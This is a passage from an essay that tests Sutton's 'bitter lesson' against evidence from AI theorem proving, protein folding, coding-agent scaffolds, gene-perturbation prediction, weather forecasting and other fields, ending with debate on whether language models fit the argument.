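| The Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with months of guidance from a mathematician | The only published form of the proof |

Claude is a general model, so at least two of these results did not need a system built for mathematics. The zeta function theorem was a byproduct of Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic had asked it to do.

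The OpenAI results are harder to classify, because a company can train a general model further on mathematics and organize many copies of it into a team. The 372 problems, which OpenAI released on October 6, look like the work of a general model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, which rules out the 10,000-agent teams that OpenAI had used before. The model made progress on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems it attempted. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

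OpenAI published the local smoothing proof on October 26 in both ordinary mathematical language and Lean. The same announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, includes a result in quantum field theory, which physicists had to review themselves because it had no formal version.

Lean also affected who got credit. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were making progress on related problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), both sides used Lean to establish when they had proved a theorem, before writing a readable explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because its formal check hadn't finished.

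The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), members of the Lean community confirmed the proof a day later with several independent checking programs. They also had to compare the formal statement with the usual one, because Lean can confirm a proof but can't check that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

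These results fit Sutton's argument well in one respect, since general models now prove theorems that no specialized prover had reached. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but the most famous result took months of guidance from an expert, Alpöge. He supplied his knowledge of mathematics in conversations with Claude, so it wasn't built into the program. It was still human knowledge, though, and nobody has measured how far Claude would have got without it.

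### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of such predictions, by a wide margin. It learned from measured structures, but its designers also built in a lot of biology and geometry:

- The program looks up related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
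- The network keeps a separate record for every pair of amino acids.
- *Triangle updates* revise each record using every possible third amino acid, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart.
- The final stage moves and rotates each amino acid's backbone as a small rigid piece, and rotating the whole protein doesn't change the network's internal calculations.
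- Penalties in training discourage impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, which aren't made of amino acids and don't fit AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces. It replaces the final stage with a *diffusion* network, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. It drops the rigid pieces, the built-in treatment of rotation and the bond penalties, and shrinks the part of the network that processes related sequences, but it keeps the pair records and triangle updates.

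The simpler design had some drawbacks. AlphaFold 3 sometimes produced the mirror image of part of a molecule, in 4.4% of cases on one test. It also tended to predict orderly structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, until its designers added structures predicted by an AlphaFold 2 model to the training data.

Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, also removing the pair records and triangle updates and using standard transformer layers. The network learns about rotation from randomly rotated copies of its training examples. It uses a *protein language model*, trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a large collection of sequences, instead of looking up related proteins. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely the predicted overall shape matches the actual one, with 1 as a perfect score. CASP14 is the harder test.

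| System | Source of information about related proteins | Pair records | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Lined-up sequences | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

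ESMFold is the most useful comparison for SimpleFold because both get their information from a protein language model. SimpleFold is slightly worse on the easier test and slightly better on the harder one, so ESMFold's pair representations and triangle updates apparently matter little at this scale. Both systems are far behind AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, most likely because they lack aligned sequences, which supply additional data about each protein and reflect a biological insight.

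Increasing scale hasn't closed the gap so far. Making SimpleFold 30 times as large raised its CASP14 score from 0.611 to 0.720, but the last step, which nearly doubled its size and quadrupled its training data, added only 0.008.

SimpleFold depends more on built-in biology than its design suggests. Its largest version learned from about 160,000 measured structures and nearly 9 million that AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted. Some of the knowledge in those programs therefore reached SimpleFold through its training data, much as DeiT, the vision transformer, learned from a convolutional network. Wang and colleagues also kept some built-in chemistry, including reference shapes for single amino acids from a rule-based program.

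A plain generative model has the natural advantage of being able to produce several shapes for a protein that moves. Before any training on simulated motion, SimpleFold's predictions of how much proteins vary correlated with the simulations at 0.44, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. But after such training, a version of AlphaFold 2 adapted to produce several shapes was slightly ahead, at 0.48 to SimpleFold's 0.45.

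The move from AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold supports Goldfeder and colleagues' forecast that designers will need less and less knowledge of proteins, at least for geometry. It is much weaker evidence that programs will soon be able to work without looking up related proteins.

### Scaffolds for software agents

Companies now use language models as agents that edit and test real software, usually inside a hand-written scaffold. Many developers expect better models to make these scaffolds unnecessary, as happened with o1-ioi's procedure. The programmer Zmiev (2026) argues in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* that every workflow people define becomes useless with the next model, and that elaborate workflows now make the best models worse. He limits the claim to the strongest models and accepts that smaller ones still benefit from defined workflows.

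The best evidence comes from running one model in several scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, gives the model little more than a command line. The table shows the share of programming tasks solved. Results for the first two models are from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and results for the other three are from the newer SWE-Bench Pro V2.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | More elaborate scaffolds |
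|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools), 63.7% (Anthropic's own) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% (Google's own) |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% (Pi), 96.4% (OpenCode) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% (Pi), 97.7% (OpenCode) |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% (Pi), 91.6% (OpenCode) |

The first two rows, from the 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, seem to support Zmiev. The advantage of the company's own scaffold fell from 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to two points for Gemini 3 Pro later that year. But the survey took these scores from different sources, whose settings didn't always match, and the two models come from different companies.

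The last three rows come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a much better controlled experiment that ran each model on the same 642 tasks with the same time limit. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. Pi and OpenCode both add tools for reading, searching and editing files, yet for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, one was the best scaffold and the other the worst. Adding tools evidently does not reliably improve results, although a weaker model can still be sensitive to the details of the scaffold.

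These scores are close to 100%, which limits how much any scaffold could add. A better scaffold removed 23% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% for GLM-5.3 with Pi, though the GLM difference could easily be chance. The decline is much less clear on this measure.

The choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million *tokens* (pieces of text) per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day could halve its bill by changing scaffolds, with almost no change in accuracy.

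Other comparisons partly support Zmiev. *CodeClash* (2025) had models write programs that compete in games, and replaced mini-SWE-agent with the fuller SWE-agent for three models in two games. The results were identical in four of the six cases and slightly better with SWE-agent in the other two. The models with only a command line could have installed extra tools, but none did. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), instructions to write more or fewer tests changed success rates by at most 2.6 points.

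Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports results for two models that were trained for SWE-agent and then tested on writing individual functions. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.6 without a scaffold but 39.6 inside SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. Raising the limit to 75 steps increased the SWE-agent score to 63.5, so the model had mostly been running out of steps. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with the scaffold, scoring 24.5 compared with 5.9 without it.

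That difference between models is consistent with *CodeScout* (2026), which tested a way of adding background to the task description before the agent starts. The method helped in all three scaffolds, and it helped most with models that were weaker agents.

*ReCreate* (2026) makes the strongest case that scaffolds matter. It compares five scaffolds on 300 problems, all using the same older model, GPT-4o. Of these problems, 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, but only 52 by all five. The best single scaffold solved 147, and *ReCreate* treats the remaining 37 of the 184 as problems that a better scaffold could solve. That probably overestimates the possible gain, because five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, about 65% of the variation in success came from differences between runs, not from the task,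 model or scaffold.

*ReCreate* concludes that programs, rather than people, should improve scaffolds, which would make scaffold design another problem for search and learning. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with only a command line and revised its own scaffold using feedback from its attempts. It solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified, while mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, has reached about 74% with a strong model. The underlying models may differ, but automatic design has yet to show a clear advantage over the simple scaffold.

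## Where built-in knowledge still wins

On some problems, hand-built methods and simple models with strong assumptions still beat larger learned systems. In some of these cases, the learned system will probably overtake them with more data or computation, but in others the cause of the gap will remain.

### Gene experiments with few examples

Biologists can turn a gene up or down in living cells, which they call a *perturbation*, and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, so laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of them. Several research groups have trained large networks on gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to predict the effects of the rest.

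In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep networks, five of them large pretrained models. They used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested how well they predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

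The main alternative to the seven networks is a rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts that the pair will raise it by 1.5. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors.

By design, the additive rule can't predict *interactions*, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the single effects. None of the seven networks identified interactions better than a model that always predicts no change from an untreated cell, even though interactions are the best reason to want a network here. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would amplify each other, and when they did, they were right even less often.

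For genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a small linear model or even the average of all the training perturbations. The most accurate method was the linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly more than using random numbers.

This result counts against large networks, but it is hardly evidence for building in biologists' knowledge. GEARS, one of the networks that the additive rule outperformed, uses an expert-compiled database of gene functions, while the only biology in the rule is the assumption that effects add up. That assumption helps most when data are scarce, as built-in symmetry does in molecular force fields, but unlike symmetry it is only roughly true. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, so the rule has a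 minimum error that a better-trained network could get below.

Other researchers dispute how the models were tested. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* traces the problem to the usual error measures, such as mean squared error. If a perturbation strongly affects only a few genes, a model can score well on these measures by predicting close to the average for every gene. On measures that give more weight to the informative genes, or that compare rankings, the deep models beat the average and the linear model across 14 datasets, and sometimes the additive rule too. *Systema*, however, found simple averages about as good as three established methods on ten datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as unresolved and recommends choosing the measure to suit the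 intended use.

The dispute continued in November 2026, when Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, reversed the task. Given a set of altered cells, a program has to name the gene that someone turned down, out of 1,157 candidates. Their linear method, BiPert-ID, works in three steps:

1. For each gene, it averages the effect of turning that gene down across the cell types in the training data, after subtracting the response that all perturbations share.
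2. It measures how the unknown cells differ from untreated cells of the same type.
3. It ranks the candidates by how closely their average effect matches this difference, and by how far the candidate gene's own activity has dropped.

The second part of step 3 relies on the built-in knowledge that turning a gene down lowers its own activity. The table compares how often this method and ExPert, a deep network, had the right gene among their top ten guesses.

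| What the training data lacked | ExPert | BiPert-ID |
|---|---|---|
| The cell line | 42.6% | 53.9% |
| The donor of the cells | 25.8% | 38.1% |
| Only the condition of the cells | 75.2% | 44.2% |

The deep network is far better when it has been trained on cells from the same donor, and worse when the cells are really new. Its training data include many cells but few kinds of cell, and the number of kinds matters more for this test. More outside knowledge would not necessarily help. In a related test of predicting effects in new cell lines, Sharma and Zelezniak's linear model had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured changes, while a general network that also received six sets of facts about genes reached 0.48.

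The linear models' lead is probably temporary. Training on other perturbations helped much more than training on ordinary cells, so the shortage is of perturbation data, and laboratories are producing more of it. Better training methods could also reduce the amount of data that general learning methods need to pull ahead, as they did in translation for languages with little text.

### Forecasting from short histories

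Some data can't be produced any faster. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop designing general neural networks for time series (sequences of measurements such as daily electricity demand or share prices) and instead build models for one field at a time.

One obstacle to a general forecasting model is that the fields it covers have little in common. Weather depends on mountains and air pressure, while share prices depend on news and other markets. A network that has to accept any sequence of numbers usually leaves this context out, which limits how accurate it can be. A specialized model can include the context and avoid that limit.

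The other reason is that, according to Ma and colleagues, the error in learning a process from its own history can't shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the length of time the data cover. An economist with 50 years of inflation figures would need 200 years' worth to halve the error, and measuring inflation daily instead of monthly would not replace the missing years. In one standard collection, the traffic and electricity data each have nearly 200,000 time points, but four of the ten fields, including stocks and healthcare, have no more than 2,500.

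They also cite forecasting contests. In one, 3,225 teams predicted share prices at the close of trading, and the winner combined hand-designed features with decision trees and ordinary neural networks. None of the leading solutions they checked used the networks that researchers had designed for time series in general. Even on those researchers' own tests, a single linear layer can come close to much more elaborate networks. Another study found that almost any of eight networks could come first if the experimenter picked suitable settings.

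This is good evidence against one line of research, but weaker evidence for built-in knowledge. The contest winners resemble Breiman's chlorine detector, in which people designed the features and a general method learned how to use them. Traditional forecasting formulas, which often beat neural networks on mixed collections of data, contain no knowledge of any field. *Exponential smoothing*, for example, predicts a weighted average of past values, with smaller weights for older ones.

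The shortage of historical data looks permanent for slow processes such as economic cycles, so forecasters will need other information, though it doesn't have to come from a human designer. As an alternative to specialized models, Ma and colleagues suggest methods that learn how to adapt to a new field, such as a language model that works as a scientist and builds the forecasting model itself. These methods resemble the "meta-methods" that Sutton recommends.

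### Record-breaking weather

Physics-based weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move between blocks of the atmosphere. Learned models have no equations built in and predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. They are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a physics model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations, so learned models depend on a physics model for their training data.

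Learned models now beat physics-based ones on most average scores, but those scores depend mostly on ordinary days, and an unprecedented heatwave is outside the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind speed at a location on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind, counting each map point and time separately. They then compared three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics forecast.

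Over all days, two of the three learned models predicted temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every range. The learned models underestimated the heat in heatwaves and the cold in cold spells, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They behaved as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme values in their training data, which the equations in HRES do not have. According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, one of the paper's authors, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

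Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the two kinds of forecast had different goals. The learned models were trained to minimize squared error, which favors forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of a record 40°C and an 80% chance of 34°C, the best forecast by squared error is 35.2°C, which gives no warning of a record even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. HRES is a single simulation, so it can predict 40°C.

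Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this by also scaling each model's forecasts up and down, which should help a model whose forecasts are merely too moderate. HRES still identified records better.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely use the raw output. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

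| | Physics ensemble | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over physics, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The raw physics ensemble forecast too few records. The correction fixed most of its outright misses but made it forecast too many. The learned ensembles forecast about the right number.

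The result depends somewhat on which data are treated as the actual weather. The figures above use the starting point of each HRES forecast, which both learned models had trained on. Only 51% of the records in ERA5 are also records in these starting points, and only 40% of those in the starting points are also records in ERA5. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check. Against these, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half.

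Wessel and colleagues' comparison is fairer for heat, so the claim that physics-based models forecast record heat better no longer holds. However, they tested only one year and one variable, and nobody has repeated Zhang and colleagues' tests of record cold and wind in the same way.

Tropical cyclones are another extreme that is rare in the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 of them. The two in daily use beat the physics ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the year's storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, for the second season in a row. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*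 (2026) claims the forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

Learned weather models have replaced physics in the forecast itself, but most still depend on it for their data, which these comparisons don't test. They were trained on data that a physics model produced, and they start each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, which combines observations with a physics forecast. The first models that forecast directly from observations have appeared, but they don't yet match the others.

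### NetHack and rare rewards

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which a player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, fetches an amulet and carries it back out. The levels are different in every game, death is permanent, and a win usually takes tens of thousands of turns. In a 2021 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hand-written bots competed against neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The best bot, AutoAscend, was a collection of rules for situations such as fighting, eating and praying. The median score of the hand-written bots was more than four times that of the learned ones, although none came close to finishing the game.

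Learning from a final win or loss is very hard in such a game. If a win depended on 100 critical decisions and an untrained player got each right 90% of the time, it would win about one game in 38,000. AutoAscend's programmers didn't need a win to learn from, because they already knew, for example, that a starving character should eat.

One way around this is to learn from a player who is already competent. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Ulyana Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks to imitate the bot AutoAscend, using a huge number of its games. Their best network clearly improved on earlier ones, but neither more data nor a larger network was enough to match AutoAscend.

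Unlike those networks, language models were trained on players' guides to the game. In late 2024 this advantage didn't help much. On BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, the best model got about 1.5% of the way through NetHack on average. That figure is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which are much better at long tasks. They can also write programs, so an agent could write and improve its own version of AutoAscend, and a general method would then produce the kind of bot that people used to write by hand. Learning from rare rewards will always be difficult, but a system that can learn the rules of thumb from text doesn't have to discover them from rewards.

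### Equations with a known right answer

Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air flows over a wing or heat spreads through metal. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the solution step by step. Many researchers have trained networks to produce the solution directly, and report that the networks are far faster than standard solvers.

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on solving fluid equations with machine learning in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 had compared their neural network with a weak baseline. Some used an outdated or inefficient solver. Others compared a fast, rough answer from the network with a slow, precise one from the solver.

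An invented example shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose a solver takes 64 seconds, and a network takes one second but has 16 times the error. The network's apparent 64-fold speedup disappears if the user gives the solver a grid four times as coarse. For a common type of solver in two dimensions, this multiplies the error by 16. It also divides the work by 64, because the solver uses a quarter as many points in each direction and a quarter as many time steps. The solver then matches the network in both speed and accuracy, without any training.

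McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tend not to publish failures, so the true record of learned solvers is probably worse than the published one.

Standard solvers also let users control the error, an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of the comparison. Users can make the grid finer and check that the answer converges, and for many equations mathematicians have proved how quickly the error shrinks. A trained network offers no such control, and its accuracy on past tests doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new wing.

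This also helps explain why learning has done so much better in weather forecasting. Weather models have to approximate clouds and other processes smaller than their grid cells, so a network can learn from observations to correct their mistakes. When the equation defines the right answer, a learned solver can improve on a standard one only in speed. The advantage in speed could still shift toward learning, since a network can supply a first guess for a standard solver to refine and check, much as Lean checks proofs written by a language model, but the check will always be needed.

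### Cars and robots

Designers of self-driving cars have usually divided the task into modules. One module finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will move, and a third plans a path. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Modules let engineers test each part separately and add firm rules, such as stopping at a red light, but one module's mistakes can carry over into the next, as they did in speech recognition.

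Evidence that self-driving cars are safe accumulates slowly because serious accidents are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A program also can't learn to avoid fatal crashes by trial and error on real roads, because its errors could kill people.

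Waymo, which started with a modular design and detailed maps, has the strongest safety record. Its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Tesla moved towards end-to-end learning in 2024 by replacing most of its hand-written driving code with a network trained on video. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without an employee in the car in January 2026.

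Waymo's lead is weak evidence for modules, because its cars also carry laser and radar sensors, which Tesla's don't, and the company started much earlier. Most of its modules are neural networks, so the designed parts are mainly the maps, the sensors and the divisions between modules. In late 2025 Waymo described a system that trains end to end but still produces explicit lists of objects and roads along the way, so that other programs can check them. The industry seems to be giving up separately trained modules faster than explicit safety checks.

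Where practice is easy to get, end-to-end learning has already beaten a modular design in a physical machine. In *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023), Yunlong Song and colleagues compared two controllers for racing drones. One planned a path through the gates and then calculated the motor commands to follow it. The other learned by trial and error in a simulator to choose commands directly, and it performed better. Song and colleagues concluded that the first controller did worse because following a planned path limited how the drone could respond when the air or the motors behaved unexpectedly.

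The simulator contained the physics of flight, so here too the learned system got its experience from a model that people had built. Simulating how a hand folds a wet towel is much harder. A robot that practices on real towels can learn only as fast as it can move, though robots in a large fleet can share what they learn.

### Coding agents against specialists

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than the one-to-one comparisons so far. It measures whether a general agent, given a scientific problem and its data, can build something as good as specialists have. Its 90 problems come from papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. Each agent received the data and a task description, but not the paper or its method. The agent had four hours, at most one graphics processor and no web search.

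The strongest of 12 agents ran Claude Opus 4.7. It matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. The first column of figures below shows the median for the ten agents that the researchers analyzed in detail.

| Field | Matched or beaten, median agent | Matched or beaten, Opus 4.7 | Beaten by over 10%, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
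| Protein biology | 37.5% | 56.2% | 12.5% |
| Cell biology | 35.5% | 54.8% | 22.6% |
| Physical modeling | 26.9% | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| Molecular design | 18.2% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modeling | 17.9% | 21.4% | 7.1% |

The agents could submit answers repeatedly and see their scores on the test data, which the human researchers may not have been able to do. But the researchers had far longer than four hours, and about a quarter of the agents' failures were due to a lack of time or computation.

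Choosing the wrong method was the most common cause of failure, at 45%. Agents tended to turn every problem into ordinary prediction from labeled examples, though this approach also produced nearly half of their successes. Only 8% of successes came from an alternative the agent had reasoned out from the science. Agents matched the published result in 38% of attempts when they happened to choose the same broad type of method as the paper, compared with 30% when they did not. This modest advantage for the specialists' choice may partly reflect easier tasks.

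Nearly all the published methods are machine learning systems that specialists adapted to a scientific problem, not hand-built programs like GNU Go or Systran. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how much the specialists' choice of inductive bias helps.

A check on the benchmark suggests that the agents lack more than this knowledge. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce the methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on 30 of the 90 tasks. The same model had fully matched the published result on 33 tasks when it didn't have the papers and could use any method.

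## Whether language models fit the argument

Much of the best recent evidence for general methods comes from language models, which now translate, write programs and prove theorems without a separate design for each task. They use enormous computation, which fits Sutton's argument. But they learn from trillions of words that people wrote, whereas AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program without training on human games. Researchers therefore disagree about whether language models support Sutton's argument or are an example of what he warned against.

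Many of the people who build language models think the models fit the argument. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) explains that researchers often ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from more computation. They assume that language models do, but Sutton isn't so sure.

### Sutton's objections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the question to Sutton in September 2025, in an interview called *Richard Sutton*. Sutton's argument has four parts:

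1. Language models improve with more computation, but only up to the limits of the internet.
2. Training them on text is "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".
3. A system that learns from its own experience can get more data without people, so it can scale further.
4. Researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and more scalable methods overtake them.

He expects language models to become another case of human knowledge losing to computation.

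The supply of text is limited. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model that year. A common rule of thumb is to increase a model's size in proportion to its training text. Since the computation needed for training is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text, using 20 times as much text would take about 400 times as much computation. If the computation used for training grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching that level would take between six and seven years.

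The fourth part is weaker. Sutton says that starting from human knowledge has always been bad in practice, though it doesn't have to be, and he admits that he is speculating about why. "Always" is too strong, because convolutional networks kept their built-in assumption about images and still matched transformers after training on 4 billion images.

Sutton also objects that language models have no goal and no way to find out whether they were right. When a model answers a customer, nothing the customer does next will change the network. Patel replied that a model can notice a mistake partway through a math problem and try another approach. Sutton doesn't think that is enough, because he believes a surprise should change what the system knows from then on.

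This is a good objection to a model that has only learned to predict text. It is weaker once a company trains the model further by reinforcement learning, since a model that has to find a proof has a goal, and a proof checker can verify whether it succeeded. Sutton granted that models can have a goal in mathematics, but he considers mathematics a special case because a program can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, while it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

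Sutton is less hostile to language models than this suggests. AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", and methods that drew on human knowledge "strong" ones. He told Patel that the weak methods had "just totally won", and that he found the success of neural networks at language surprising and gratifying. So he counts language models as a win for learning over hand-written rules, and expects them to lose only to a kind of system that nobody has yet built with the same generality. He also called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next 70 years.

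Patel replied to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, October 2025). He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not put civilization on a dead-end track. He also argued that predicting text is a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, seeing the correct next token can supply up to about 16 bits of information, while learning only whether a guess was right supplies at most one. That makes human text a very efficient place to start, which supports Patel's main point.

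### Learning from experience

Sutton set out his alternative with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents that differ from the language models of the time in four ways:

- An agent would learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, not from short, separate conversations.
- It would act through software and machines, and observe the results, as well as exchanging text with people.
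- Its rewards would come from the effects of its actions, not from a person's opinion of them.
- It would plan by predicting those effects, and would not have to reason in human language.

The change in rewards matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument. Suppose an agent invents cake recipes. An expert could score each recipe before anyone bakes it, or someone could eat the cake and report how it tasted. An agent that learns from the expert's scores will never discover a good cake whose recipe looks bad to the expert. Silver and Sutton therefore think that judging in advance usually limits how well an agent can perform.

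They would still give people a role. If a user asked to get fitter, the system's reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system could adjust the formula if the user was unhappy with the results. Someone or something still has to decide which measurements represent fitness, so this design also needs human judgment, though much less.

Their main example is AlphaProof, the theorem prover that DeepMind entered in the 2024 mathematical olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million. But many of the problems it practiced on came from people, and DeepMind had used a language model to translate about a million of them into Lean.

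In July 2026 Sutton left the AI company Keen Technologies with his former student Khurram Javed to found Oak Lab. They eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as it acts, using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. (A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts.) The founders believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. On this view, an agent must constantly update its approximations. They told Sequoia Capital that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". Sutton also told Sequoia that, by his estimate, language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

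*The Oak Architecture*, a talk Sutton gave at NeurIPS in 2025, describes a design in which every component keeps learning and every learned weight has its own learning rate. Standard training adjusts all the weights after each error, so it also learns from noise. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post updates IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's. The algorithm raises a weight's learning rate when successive errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction, which tends to happen when an input really predicts something. It lowers the rate when errors push the weight back and forth, which tends to happen with noise. In Oak Lab's tests, the new version found the real pattern where standard training did not, but this is very far from a trillion-parameter agent.

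Other researchers have started companies with similar aims. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver left Google DeepMind in January to found Ineffable Intelligence, and that Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to found Core Automation, which also aims at continual learning. Sara Hooker, who has criticized scaling, has started Adaption Labs to build models that adapt efficiently to each task.

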